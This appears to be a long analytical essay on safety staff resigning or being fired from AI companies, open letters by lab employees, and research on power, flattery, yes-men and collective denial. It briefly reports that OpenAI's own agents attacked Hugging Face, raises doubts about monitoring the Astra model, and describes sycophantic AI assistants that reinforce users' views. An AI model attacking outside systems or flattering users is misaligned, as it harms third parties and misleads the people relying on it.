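*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within a week of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises and that he had seen how hard it is to act on one's values. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Both said they left because of their beliefs, but Hitzig's objection was to how OpenAI planned to make money and had little to do with extinction.

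Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, also over his beliefs. OpenAI then dismissed three people from its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack that its own agents carried out on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

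OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. Korbak said the company told him, but would not put in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns to the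 press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the alleged violations were. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches. Either way, OpenAI lost three people who wanted outside auditors to have close access to it. The three also said that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

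The same week, David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He described his former colleagues as smart people who work hard and try to make good choices, so his complaint wasn't about anyone's misconduct. He believed OpenAI's habit of trial and error was no longer good enough and AI companies should copy the layers of backup used in nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

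OpenAI can hire someone else to write its safety reports, but people who share Robinson's view of the pace are now less likely to apply. Still, the company could act on bad news even after losing worried staff. In the same week, Constantin notes, it shelved a version of Astra that had failed its safety tests.

### How many people leave

Public resignations are not representative of departures in general. People who leave over safety have a reason to explain why publicly, while people who leave because they find the company too cautious, or want to live nearer their parents, usually leave without a public explanation.

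The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The made-up company above, where worried staff leave three times as fast as the rest, would keep 65 percent of its original staff for two years. A company where 19 percent of staff leave each year, regardless of what they believe, would keep about the same share. OpenAI's figure is therefore consistent with dissenters leaving much faster than their colleagues or at the same rate.

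The only well-known figure for a particular role comes from Kokotajlo, who estimated in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. That is much faster than the company's overall departure rate, and he thought people had given up one by one. But by then he was a critic estimating from outside, and any moves to other work inside OpenAI would also have reduced the number. Both his figure and SignalFire's are old, given how much the companies have changed since.

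### The worried people who stayed

Departures have not removed everyone who worries from AI companies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, staff at several of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would soon grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and eventually more than 1,300.

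Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes figures from Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn headcounts to calculate what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening.

| Company | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

One would expect this difference if worried people had been moving to Anthropic or choosing it in the first place. Jan Leike, for example, signed as an Anthropic employee. But the difference might also reflect who circulated the letter, or the fact that Anthropic's staff knew their chief executive and several co-founders had signed.

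For most signers, signing the letter was hardly dissent. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signers did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

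Some people did take more of a risk. Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed this approach to AI on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). In the list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the first day's signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have feared their employers' reaction, or just not wanted strangers writing to them. A few people went much further than the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in a comment that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

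An earlier letter is a better example of voice in Hirschman's sense. In February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's limits on military uses of AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that they asked their employers not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. It is harder to ask an employer to turn down a powerful customer than to ask for government action.

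Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed parts of Coxon's criticism and stayed at Anthropic. Both expressed fear of the technology, as did most signers of the July letter. People who doubt that their company should be building the technology have more reason to leave than people who only fear it. Departures could therefore leave a company full of people who fear the technology but nearly all agree that the company should keep building it.

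### Following the same people

Nobody has published repeated measures of what staff at one frontier company believe, so there is no way to tell how much departures have changed opinion at any of them. An ordinary anonymous survey wouldn't be enough, because it can't match this year's answers to last year's. The company, or preferably an outside body that staff trust, would have to follow the same individuals. If the company hired nobody, the change in the worried share would then split into two parts:

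(stayers now − the same stayers before) + (stayers before − everyone before).

The first part comes from people changing their minds, and the second comes from departures. In the example, 50 percent of all staff were worried at the start, but only 32 percent of the eventual stayers were, so departures account for the whole 18-point fall. If the final survey had found only 25 percent worried, the additional 7-point fall would have come from people changing their minds. If the organization also hires, the calculation must include a third part for recruits.

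The survey should also keep questioning people after they leave. If they become more worried while similar colleagues who stayed do not, their old workplace might have been reducing their worry, their new colleagues might be increasing it, or both.

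## Power, overconfidence and filtered information around chief executives

Worried staff who stay at a company may still have little influence on the person who runs it. They might say what they think, but the chief executive might give it too little weight. Or they might soften their concerns or keep quiet, so that the chief executive reasons well from bad information. In both cases, the leader sincerely believes something that the staff's knowledge doesn't support. Preventing this requires both candid reports and a leader who takes them seriously.

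### Betting on six questions

*Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments on whether feeling powerful makes people overconfident. In one, people wrote about a time when they had power over others or a time when they lacked it, then answered six factual questions and bet money on how well they had done. According to a University of Southern California summary, *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), the people who had written about having power lost money, while the others bet more cautiously and didn't.

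Another experiment put people in high-power or low-power roles and gave them random scores on a fake test of leadership ability. People in the powerful role again lost more money, unless their scores had indicated that they were poor leaders. Power therefore seems to cause overconfidence only in people who feel capable of doing the job. A founder who has turned an unlikely idea into a trillion-dollar company has little reason to doubt their ability to lead.

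### How much advice people take

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, measured what people do when somebody disagrees with them:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who guesses that a university charges $30,000, hears another person guess $40,000 and settles on $32,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. If neither person knows more than the other, the best weight is usually about 0.5.

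In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote about having power, lacking power or what they had recently eaten, and saw someone else's estimates as advice. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. But the advice was always correct, so anyone who ignored it was bound to do worse.

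In the last experiment, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities and then saw an earlier student's real guesses, which varied in quality.

| | Wrote about having power | Wrote about lacking power |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Average final error | $10,015 | $8,748 |
| Average error if they had always split the difference | $8,473 | $8,250 |

The paper describes the powerful group's final answers as significantly less accurate, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about 9 percent of the time. Both groups used too little of the advice, and there is better evidence that the powerful group lost more accuracy by doing so. Its members ended up $1,542 further from the truth than if they had always averaged their own estimates with the advice, compared with $498 for the other group.

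See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, along with some of their coworkers. People with more power at work were more confident and, according to their coworkers, took slightly less advice. The link between power and taking advice was very weak, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as coworkers' ratings of the person's leadership.

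### A few minutes of feeling powerful

Most of these experiments use a short writing task as a substitute for actual power, and studies using similar methods have replicated poorly. In a 2006 experiment, people who had written about having power were worse at taking another person's point of view. Many Labs 3 repeated the experiment with nearly 3,000 people, and the effect fell from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.03. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists this as a failed replication. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried three more samples. One showed a tendency in the expected direction, the other two didn't, and the combined result was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a moderate one.

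The writing task may not make people feel powerful. In the first two of three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the standard methods failed to change how powerful people felt. See and colleagues checked for this, but they asked how powerful the remembered situation had made people feel, which is weak evidence of how they felt while guessing tuition fees. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, arguing that its effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Someone who struggles to remember having power might end up feeling less powerful than before.

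These failures concern other effects of power, so they don't directly contradict the findings on confidence. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) offers some support for those findings. The researchers asked students to imagine either choosing a flatmate or desperately needing a room. The students rated how well they understood simple procedures, such as tying a tie or cooking pasta, and then explained them in writing. Students who had imagined choosing a flatmate rated their understanding 4.43 out of 7 on average, while judges who read their explanations rated it 3.88. For students who had imagined needing a room, the averages were 4.24 and 4.20. The researchers had not planned this analysis. They also tested whether power makes people think they understand how devices such as zips and toilets work. Power had a small effect in the first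 study and none in the second, which had more participants.

Power probably makes people somewhat more confident, but the laboratory evidence doesn't establish how much. An hour-long experiment also can't show what happens after ten years in charge. The effect might grow, or an executive might get used to the feeling and stop noticing it.

### Overconfidence in front of an audience

A chief executive makes many decisions in public. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017), in *Pride before the fall*, examined how deciding in public affects whether overconfident people stick with a failing investment. They measured overconfidence by asking general knowledge questions and comparing how sure people with similar scores were of their answers.

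In the first study, 105 students decided whether to keep putting €1,000 into a company as its prospects worsened. By the third round it offered a 20 percent chance of €1,900 and an 80 percent chance of €600, which is worth

0.2 × 1,900 + 0.8 × 600 = €860.

The students expected to have to justify their decisions to a group they had just met, and the more confident ones were keener to carry on. In a second study, 121 students made a similar decision alone, and the more confident ones were less keen to carry on. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so they ran two more studies that compared public and private decisions directly.

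Across all four studies, confidence had a correlation of 0.20 with carrying on when decisions were public and −0.13 when they were private. The negative correlation could easily be due to chance, and Ronay and colleagues say they don't know whether privacy reverses the effect or just removes it. The public correlation is modest, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in people's decisions.

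In both of the later studies, confident people who had to answer to others tended to think that sticking with the product would help their careers. This casts some doubt on the hope that public scrutiny will keep executives honest. Tetlock found in experiments that people judge better when they expect to justify themselves, but an overconfident leader may see scrutiny as a chance to look heroic.

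### Paying for agreement

The leaders discussed so far received honest advice but used it badly. In *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explained why advice might not be honest even if the leader sincerely wants the truth.

Suppose a boss asks an engineer to look into a question. The boss has a rough opinion about the answer but can't observe whether the engineer does the work properly. The boss and a careful engineer will both tend to get close to the truth, so their answers should usually be fairly close to each other. It therefore makes sense for the boss to reward answers that match, because this gives the engineer a reason to work hard. But it also gives the engineer a reason to find out what the boss thinks and move the answer towards it.

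Suppose the boss thinks a new safeguard will take 6 months, and the engineer's investigation suggests 12. The two estimates are equally reliable, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 4 months. If the engineer reports 12, the boss should average the two estimates and get 9.

Now suppose the engineer has heard that the boss thinks 6, but the rumour could itself be off by about 4 months. An engineer who wants to match the boss will combine the rumour with their own estimate. The rumour is the better guide to the boss's opinion, because it contains one error where the engineer's estimate differs from the boss's by two. It therefore gets twice the weight:

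report = ⅓ × 12 + ⅔ × 6 = 8.

If the engineer knows exactly what the boss thinks, the report is simply 6.

| What the engineer knows of the boss's opinion | Report | Average of report and boss's opinion | Real standard error of that average | Standard error if the report were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 9 months | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
| A rumour | 8 months | 7 months | 3.7 months | 2.8 months |
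| Everything | 6 months | 6 months | 4.0 months | 2.8 months |

In the last row, the boss learns nothing from the report. But a boss who believes the report is independent will think two people reached the same answer separately, and will become more confident in a figure that is probably too low.

The boss in Prendergast's model, by contrast, knows that the engineer shades the report. This prevents false confidence, but the information is still lost because the boss can't tell exactly what the engineer had heard. If the boss stopped rewarding agreement, the engineer would have less reason to investigate, so the company has to give up some effort to get more honesty.

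With errors as large as these, two honest estimates would differ by more than a month 86 percent of the time. If staff nearly always arrive at their boss's own figure, that is a warning sign that the boss may be influencing their estimates.

The two processes also make each other worse. If the engineer reports 8 months and the boss gives that report a weight of 0.19, as the powerful participants in See and colleagues' study did, the boss's estimate rises from 6 months to about 6.4. An honest report, given fair weight, would have raised it to 9.

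Staff at a frontier AI company can usually learn their chief executive's views on major questions directly. Dario Amodei, for example, has published long essays explaining why Anthropic should build powerful AI, so an employee who wanted to agree with him would know what to say.

### Flattery and silence

In *Set Up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed executives and the people around them to study whether agreement affects chief executives. Those who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgement. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly, and the poor performance was more likely to persist.

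This fits Prendergast's yes-men model, except that his boss lacks information, while these executives also seem to have become more confident, like the people in Fast and colleagues' experiments. But flattery was not assigned at random. Vain executives may attract flatterers, and may have been reluctant to change course even without the flattery.

Staff can also say nothing. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argued that this often begins with managers who dislike criticism and assume that they know best, that staff mostly look after themselves and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers make decisions at the top and react badly to unwelcome news. Staff compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is risky or pointless. The paper doesn't test this theory, but the theory fits well with the evidence on advice, since people whose boss gives their opinion a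 fifth of the weight have some reason to stop offering it.

An executive can easily misread silence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that staff would certainly notice it. If they would report it 90 percent of the time, hearing nothing should lower the chance to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 percent.

If they would report it only 30 percent of the time, the chance is still about 15 percent. An executive who overestimates how freely people talk will be far too reassured by silence.

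### What directors and executives were told at OpenAI

The best public evidence from an AI company concerns what OpenAI's directors heard before they fired Sam Altman in 2023. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Toner had voted to fire him, so she has an interest in the decision looking justified. Altman has attributed the dispute to misunderstandings.

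The yes-men model explains this poorly. According to Toner, the directors were part-time and depended on Altman for most of what they knew, and he left things out rather than telling them what they already thought.

The directors' other main source was a memo from Ilya Sutskever. In a 2025 deposition, he testified that most of its screenshots had come from Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of her claims with other people involved because he fully believed her. Her claims may still be true, but the board was deciding between two accounts that each came largely from one senior executive.

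There is much less evidence about what chief executives hear. If Altman really didn't know that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened people's shares, important news wasn't reaching him. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said their colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would slow the spread of bad news whatever the reason for the dismissals. Holden Karnofsky has described pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, and the people in his account knew very well which answer would cause the company trouble. None of this shows that anyone changed a report to please a chief executive.

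### Assistants that agree

Executives can now also get agreement from an AI model. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the update had made the model too flattering.

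An AI assistant is in much the same position as the engineer who knows the boss's opinion, because users often reveal their opinion in the question. For example, an executive who asks for help explaining why a six-month schedule is realistic has already shown which answer they want.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and both groups forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse predictions than those who had talked to colleagues.

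This result is close to what one might fear, but agreement may not have caused it. ChatGPT could have made people more confident by giving detailed answers, or more optimistic by extending a rising trend. Colleagues might also have made each other more cautious. One share over a short period is also a small test of accuracy.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of agreement better. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, they had people discuss political topics with chatbots that differed in how much they agreed with them. Chatbots that agreed made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. People also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased. The participants weren't running companies, and the models in both studies are now old. But a manager who picks the assistant that seems fairest could easily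 pick the one that agrees most.

### The case for frank debate at technical companies

People at AI companies often say that their leaders hear plenty of disagreement, and some evidence supports this. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed criticism of Anthropic and kept their jobs. The Anthropic employee who doubted that shares affected people's judgement had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money.

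Theory gives another reason to expect frankness. Prendergast's engineer slants the report toward the boss's opinion because the boss has nothing else to compare it with. If a test will soon show who was right, the boss can reward accuracy instead of agreement. A junior researcher who thinks a training method will fail can run it and show the chief executive the result. Technical companies settle many arguments this way, and their leaders often understand the technical details.

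The same reasoning implies that debate will be least reliable when no test will show who was right. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether the world would be safer without Anthropic, so staff who want to be thought sensible can only match the opinions of their colleagues and leaders. The public examples of frankness are mostly about how dangerous AI is, which Anthropic's leaders already say.

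Frank debate among staff also has to reach the chief executive and then change the chief executive's mind. A company could fairly easily check whether the debate gets through. It could survey staff anonymously on how likely they think it is that the company is making the world safer, and ask the chief executive to guess their answers beforehand. If the guess was much too optimistic, the debate would not be reaching the chief executive.

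## How denial spreads through a group

A company can fail to act on bad news even when everyone in it, including the chief executive, has received it. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis blamed "groupthink" for foreign policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He thought members of a close group come to feel invulnerable, explain away warnings together and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), models mathematically when one person's refusal to face bad news makes others more likely to refuse too. In the model, everyone sees the same news, and each person decides privately whether to take it in. Nobody flatters a boss or copies a colleague who might know more.

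### A project and a piece of news

Five colleagues share a project. Each can push ahead, which takes effort, or hold back. Before choosing, they all hear whether the project's prospects are good or bad. Someone who takes bad news seriously will hold back, but each person's outcome depends mostly on what the other four do.

The result comes later, and until then the colleagues live with their expectations. Hope feels better than dread, so a person may try to explain bad news away or avoid thinking about it. This takes some mental strain and leads them to put effort into a project they should have dropped. People do seem to treat bad news this way. Bénabou cites experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news about their IQ scores, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score.

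The table gives the parts of the model, with invented figures for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Each person's payoff if everyone pushes ahead after good news | 10 |
| L | Each person's payoff if everyone pushes ahead after bad news | −10 or 2 |
| a | Share of the payoff that depends on a person's own choice | 0.2 |
| c | Cost of the effort | 1 |
| m | Cost of ignoring bad news | 4 |
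| w | Weight of hope or dread, compared with the result itself | 0.5 |
| t | Share of the other people who face bad news | 0 or 1 |
| r | How sure a person who has ignored bad news is that the news was good | 0.9 or 1 |

The news is good 90 percent of the time. Someone who normally faces bad news has no reason to doubt a hopeful memory, so r, the probability that the news really was good, is 1. Someone who knows they always ignore bad news learns nothing from feeling hopeful, so r stays at 90 percent.

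Leaving out any discount for the future, a person ignores bad news if

w r [H − L + (1 − a) t L] − m − c + (1 + w) a L

is greater than zero. The first part is the comfort a person gets from believing the news was good. The rest is what they pay for it, including any damage they do by pushing ahead. Other people's choices enter only through t, which is multiplied by L. Whether denial spreads therefore depends on whether L is negative, meaning that people who push ahead after bad news hurt the others.

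### When other people's mistakes hurt

Suppose L is −10 and the other four face the bad news, so they hold back. A fifth person who does the same gets 0. If the fifth person ignores the news, they gain 0.5 × 10 = 5 from hope but lose 4 from the strain, 1 from the effort and 2 from pushing ahead. Their total is −2, so they are better off facing the news.

If the other four ignore the news, a loss of 8 is coming whatever the fifth person does. Facing that loss adds 4 in dread, for a total of −12. Someone who ignores the news loses 10 in the end and another 5 to strain and effort. But they believe there is a 90 percent chance that all is well, so they expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and half of that gives them 4 in comfort. Their total is −11, slightly better than −12.

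So each person accepts bad news if the others do and ignores it if they don't. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". All five could have had 0, but once they are in denial, nobody gains by being the only one to stop.

Worse news can make collective denial more likely. If L were only −2, a person would lose 0.2 by ignoring bad news even if everyone else ignored it, so the group would face the truth. At −10, collective denial can sustain itself. Very bad news can also shock people out of denial, but mainly when their payoff depends more on their own choices.

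### When other people's mistakes help

Now suppose L is 2, with everything else the same. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff sell ordinary mortgages. In a mild recession, the work is still worthwhile for the bank, but an employee who knew the outlook might not make the effort.

| Payoff if everyone pushes ahead after bad news | What the others do | A person who faces the news gets | A person who ignores it gets | Gain from ignoring it |
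|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Face it | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −10 | Ignore it | −12 | −11 | +1 |
| 2 | Face it | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | Ignore it | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

Here, colleagues who ignore the bad news keep working, which makes the news less bad and easier to face. This limits denial but doesn't eliminate it, and in this example each person would end up ignoring bad news about 31 percent of the time. If L were zero, what the others did would make no difference.

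Misplaced confidence of this kind can be good for a group. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, used easy and hard quizzes to change how able people thought they were. Overconfident people worked harder on a team task, and their teams earned more. Most of the gain came from the overconfident people's own extra effort. The experiment didn't test whether denial spreads.

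### Bosses and messengers

Denial should spread most from the people whose mistakes do the most damage. If one boss replaces the four colleagues, and the boss's choice matters as much to a worker as theirs did together, the worker's figures stay the same. When L is −10, the worker ignores bad news if the boss does. But a worker who puts in too much effort hardly harms the boss, so the boss has little reason to ignore bad news because the worker does. Unlike yes-men, who adjust what they report, these workers come to believe what the boss believes.

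In the model, people also have a reason to punish those who bring bad news. Suppose all five colleagues have ignored the news and already done the work when somebody reminds them of it. They can't undo the work. Each now expects −10 instead of 8 and loses 9 in comfort, so they would rather not listen and may turn on the speaker.

Before any news arrives, the same five people would want to protect someone who might force them to hear bad news. Averaged over good and bad news, a habit of denial leaves each of them worse off by 2, partly because they can't fully enjoy good news that they have reason to distrust. Protection makes denial less comfortable. If there were even a 12 percent chance of being forced to hear the bad news later, they would no longer gain by ignoring it. Bénabou explains protections for whistleblowers and free speech this way, as rules that people want in advance but resent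 when somebody uses them.

A warning is more useful before the work starts, and the group should welcome it then. But everyone still has to change course together, and they may suspect the dissenter's motives. If people cared much more about hope (w above about 1.9), they would prefer to stay in denial even at this stage.

### Space shuttles and banks

Bénabou uses the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the collapse of the energy company Enron and the financial crisis of 2008 as examples. Some of the evidence suggests that people were sincere. Enron's employees held an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company shares and could have sold at nearly any point, but most never did. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its shares until the last day. People who were only pretending to agree with their bosses would have sold.

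Some leaders also ignored warnings they received in private. An Enron vice president warned the chief executive in writing, and a governor of the Federal Reserve warned its chairman, Alan Greenspan. Fear of speaking up can't explain why the leaders ignored these warnings.

But these cases are much better evidence of denial than of its spread. Each person might have ignored the signs independently, or the companies might have hired optimists. Bénabou also chose cases that ended in disaster. He wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market.

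One detail from NASA fits the model poorly. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The managers' confidence had not spread to the engineers, even though managers decided when to launch.

### Waiting for the screams

Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) tested the central claim directly in *Heads in the Sand*. They put 465 people in groups of about 27 and told them they might have to listen to a series of unpleasant screams at the end of the session. Participants could find out straight away whether the screams were coming, or wait. Each person who found out early made any screams about 2 points quieter for the whole group, on a scale of up to 100, so choosing not to know hurt everyone.

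The researchers told some groups that 80 percent of people in an earlier group had chosen not to know, and told the other groups that 20 percent had. In the groups given the higher figure, 33 percent chose not to know, compared with 24 percent in the others. People given the higher figure also expected to feel worse than the others did if they learned that screams were coming, but no different if they learned that there would be silence. This supports Bénabou's explanation over simple conformity, which does not explain why the difference appeared only with bad news.

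Sonderegger and colleagues also asked people whether they would find out the news, given each possible share of the group that avoided it. About 42 percent would always find out, and just under 9 percent never would. Another 40 percent or so let their choice depend on the others, but only half of these followed the group. The other half became more willing to find out as more people avoided the news, a response Bénabou's model doesn't predict when ignorance does this much harm. A group with this mix couldn't end up completely ignorant, because four in ten of its members would always find out.

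The experiment is good evidence that avoidance can spread a little among strangers in an hour. The nine-point difference was only just statistically significant before the researchers adjusted for other factors. The experiment also differs from Bénabou's main model, in which colleagues have already seen the news and must explain it away. Participants in the experiment chose whether to look, which is closer to Bénabou's second version of the model, about people who avoid information.

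Other research supports parts of the idea. The University of Zurich reports that, in an experiment on air pollution with 2,031 people in India, people were more likely to avoid information when the possible consequences were more serious. Reher and colleagues (2026), whose work the university also summarizes, found that social influence had mixed effects. When people could share information, a minority passed it on, but others made less effort to find out for themselves.

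### Staff who own the shares and fear the product

Bénabou thinks collective denial is most likely with new and complex technologies that usually pay off but carry a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily escape the consequences of each other's mistakes. Anthropic fits this description in some ways. Its staff own its shares, and many of them fear what it builds. They can change jobs and sell their shares, but they would still live with the consequences if AI went badly wrong. Bénabou adds that the optimism that helps people start a company can become dangerous once the company is big enough to do serious harm.

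But employees' shares and their fear of catastrophe can have opposite effects on whether denial spreads. Suppose a test suggests that a new model is dangerous, and most of the staff ignore it and launch. The launch might raise the share price for a year but also the chance of a catastrophe. The colleagues' denial then softens the bad news for an employee who thinks mainly about the shares, as in the mortgage example, but makes it worse and harder to face for one who thinks mainly about catastrophe. We can't use the model of denial to predict whether it will spread without knowing which concern matters more to the staff.

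Many Anthropic staff clearly aren't denying the danger. In the model, anyone who accepts bad news holds back, but staff such as Evan Hubinger can accept that AI is very dangerous and still carry on if they believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the race.

They would find evidence against that belief much harder to accept. If Anthropic were making the world more dangerous, each colleague who carried on would be adding to the danger, and accepting the evidence would mean facing that. This is close to the case where L is −10, so the model gives a reason to expect denial about the company's role even among people who are frank about the technology.

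However, the model assumes everyone gets the same clear news, whereas nobody has a clear measure of whether Anthropic makes the world safer. People can explain away ambiguous evidence with little strain. If m were 1 instead of 4, a person would gain 1 by ignoring bad news even if all the others faced it. Everyone at a company might then hold the same comfortable belief without having influenced each other.

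The model does little to explain staff who dwell on the danger. Bénabou mentions that people who particularly dislike disappointment might ignore good news instead, but considers this less realistic. Fear may also give employees of a safety-focused company benefits such as a sense of purpose or their colleagues' respect, so a belief that frightens an outsider could be comfortable for them.

It also leaves out hiring and departures. In the first example, the one person who faces the news while everyone else ignores it is worst off and has the most reason to leave. Sonderegger and colleagues' simulations suggest that changes in a group's membership can matter a lot. In simulated groups made up of people who follow the others and people who never look, raising the share who never look from 10 to 20 percent raised the median share of the group avoiding the news from 22 to 100 percent.

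## Willful blindness, culpable ignorance and bullshit

Many people at organizations are somewhere between lying and honest belief. They might suspect a problem but not look into it, or repeat what the company says about itself without caring whether it is true. Someone who chooses not to find out whether anyone is screaming, for example, isn't lying, but doesn't hold a false belief either. An outsider can easily mistake such people for sincere believers.

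### Four questions

Suppose a manager tells customers that an unsafe product is safe. To work out the manager's state of mind, one can ask whether they believe the claim, whether they suspect it is false, whether they avoid finding out and whether they care if it is true.

| State | Believes the product is safe? | Suspects that it isn't? | Avoids finding out? | Cares whether it is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
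| Lying | No | Is fairly sure of it | No need | Enough to hide the answer |
| Honest error | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Self-deception | Yes | Perhaps at first | Often, without noticing | Yes, and badly wants it to be |
| Willful blindness | Unsure | Yes | Yes, on purpose | Yes, which is why they don't look |
| Culpable ignorance | Usually | Not now | Failed to look earlier | Too little at the time |
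| Bullshit | Perhaps | Perhaps | Doesn't bother to look | No |

Willful blindness means suspecting that something is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Culpable ignorance means not knowing something because of an earlier, blameworthy failure. Willful blindness can be that failure, so a manager who was willfully blind last year may be culpably ignorant now.

A willfully blind toy maker would probably keep the toy away from their own children, while a self-deceived one would let them play with it. By the same reasoning, the mortgage managers who kept their own homes before the 2008 crash were probably not willfully blind.

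### A copied deep fryer

Under American law, a person who carefully avoids knowing something can be as liable as one who knows it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied all but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It then hired a lawyer to check for American patents, but didn't mention the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha supplied its fryers to an American company that sold them.

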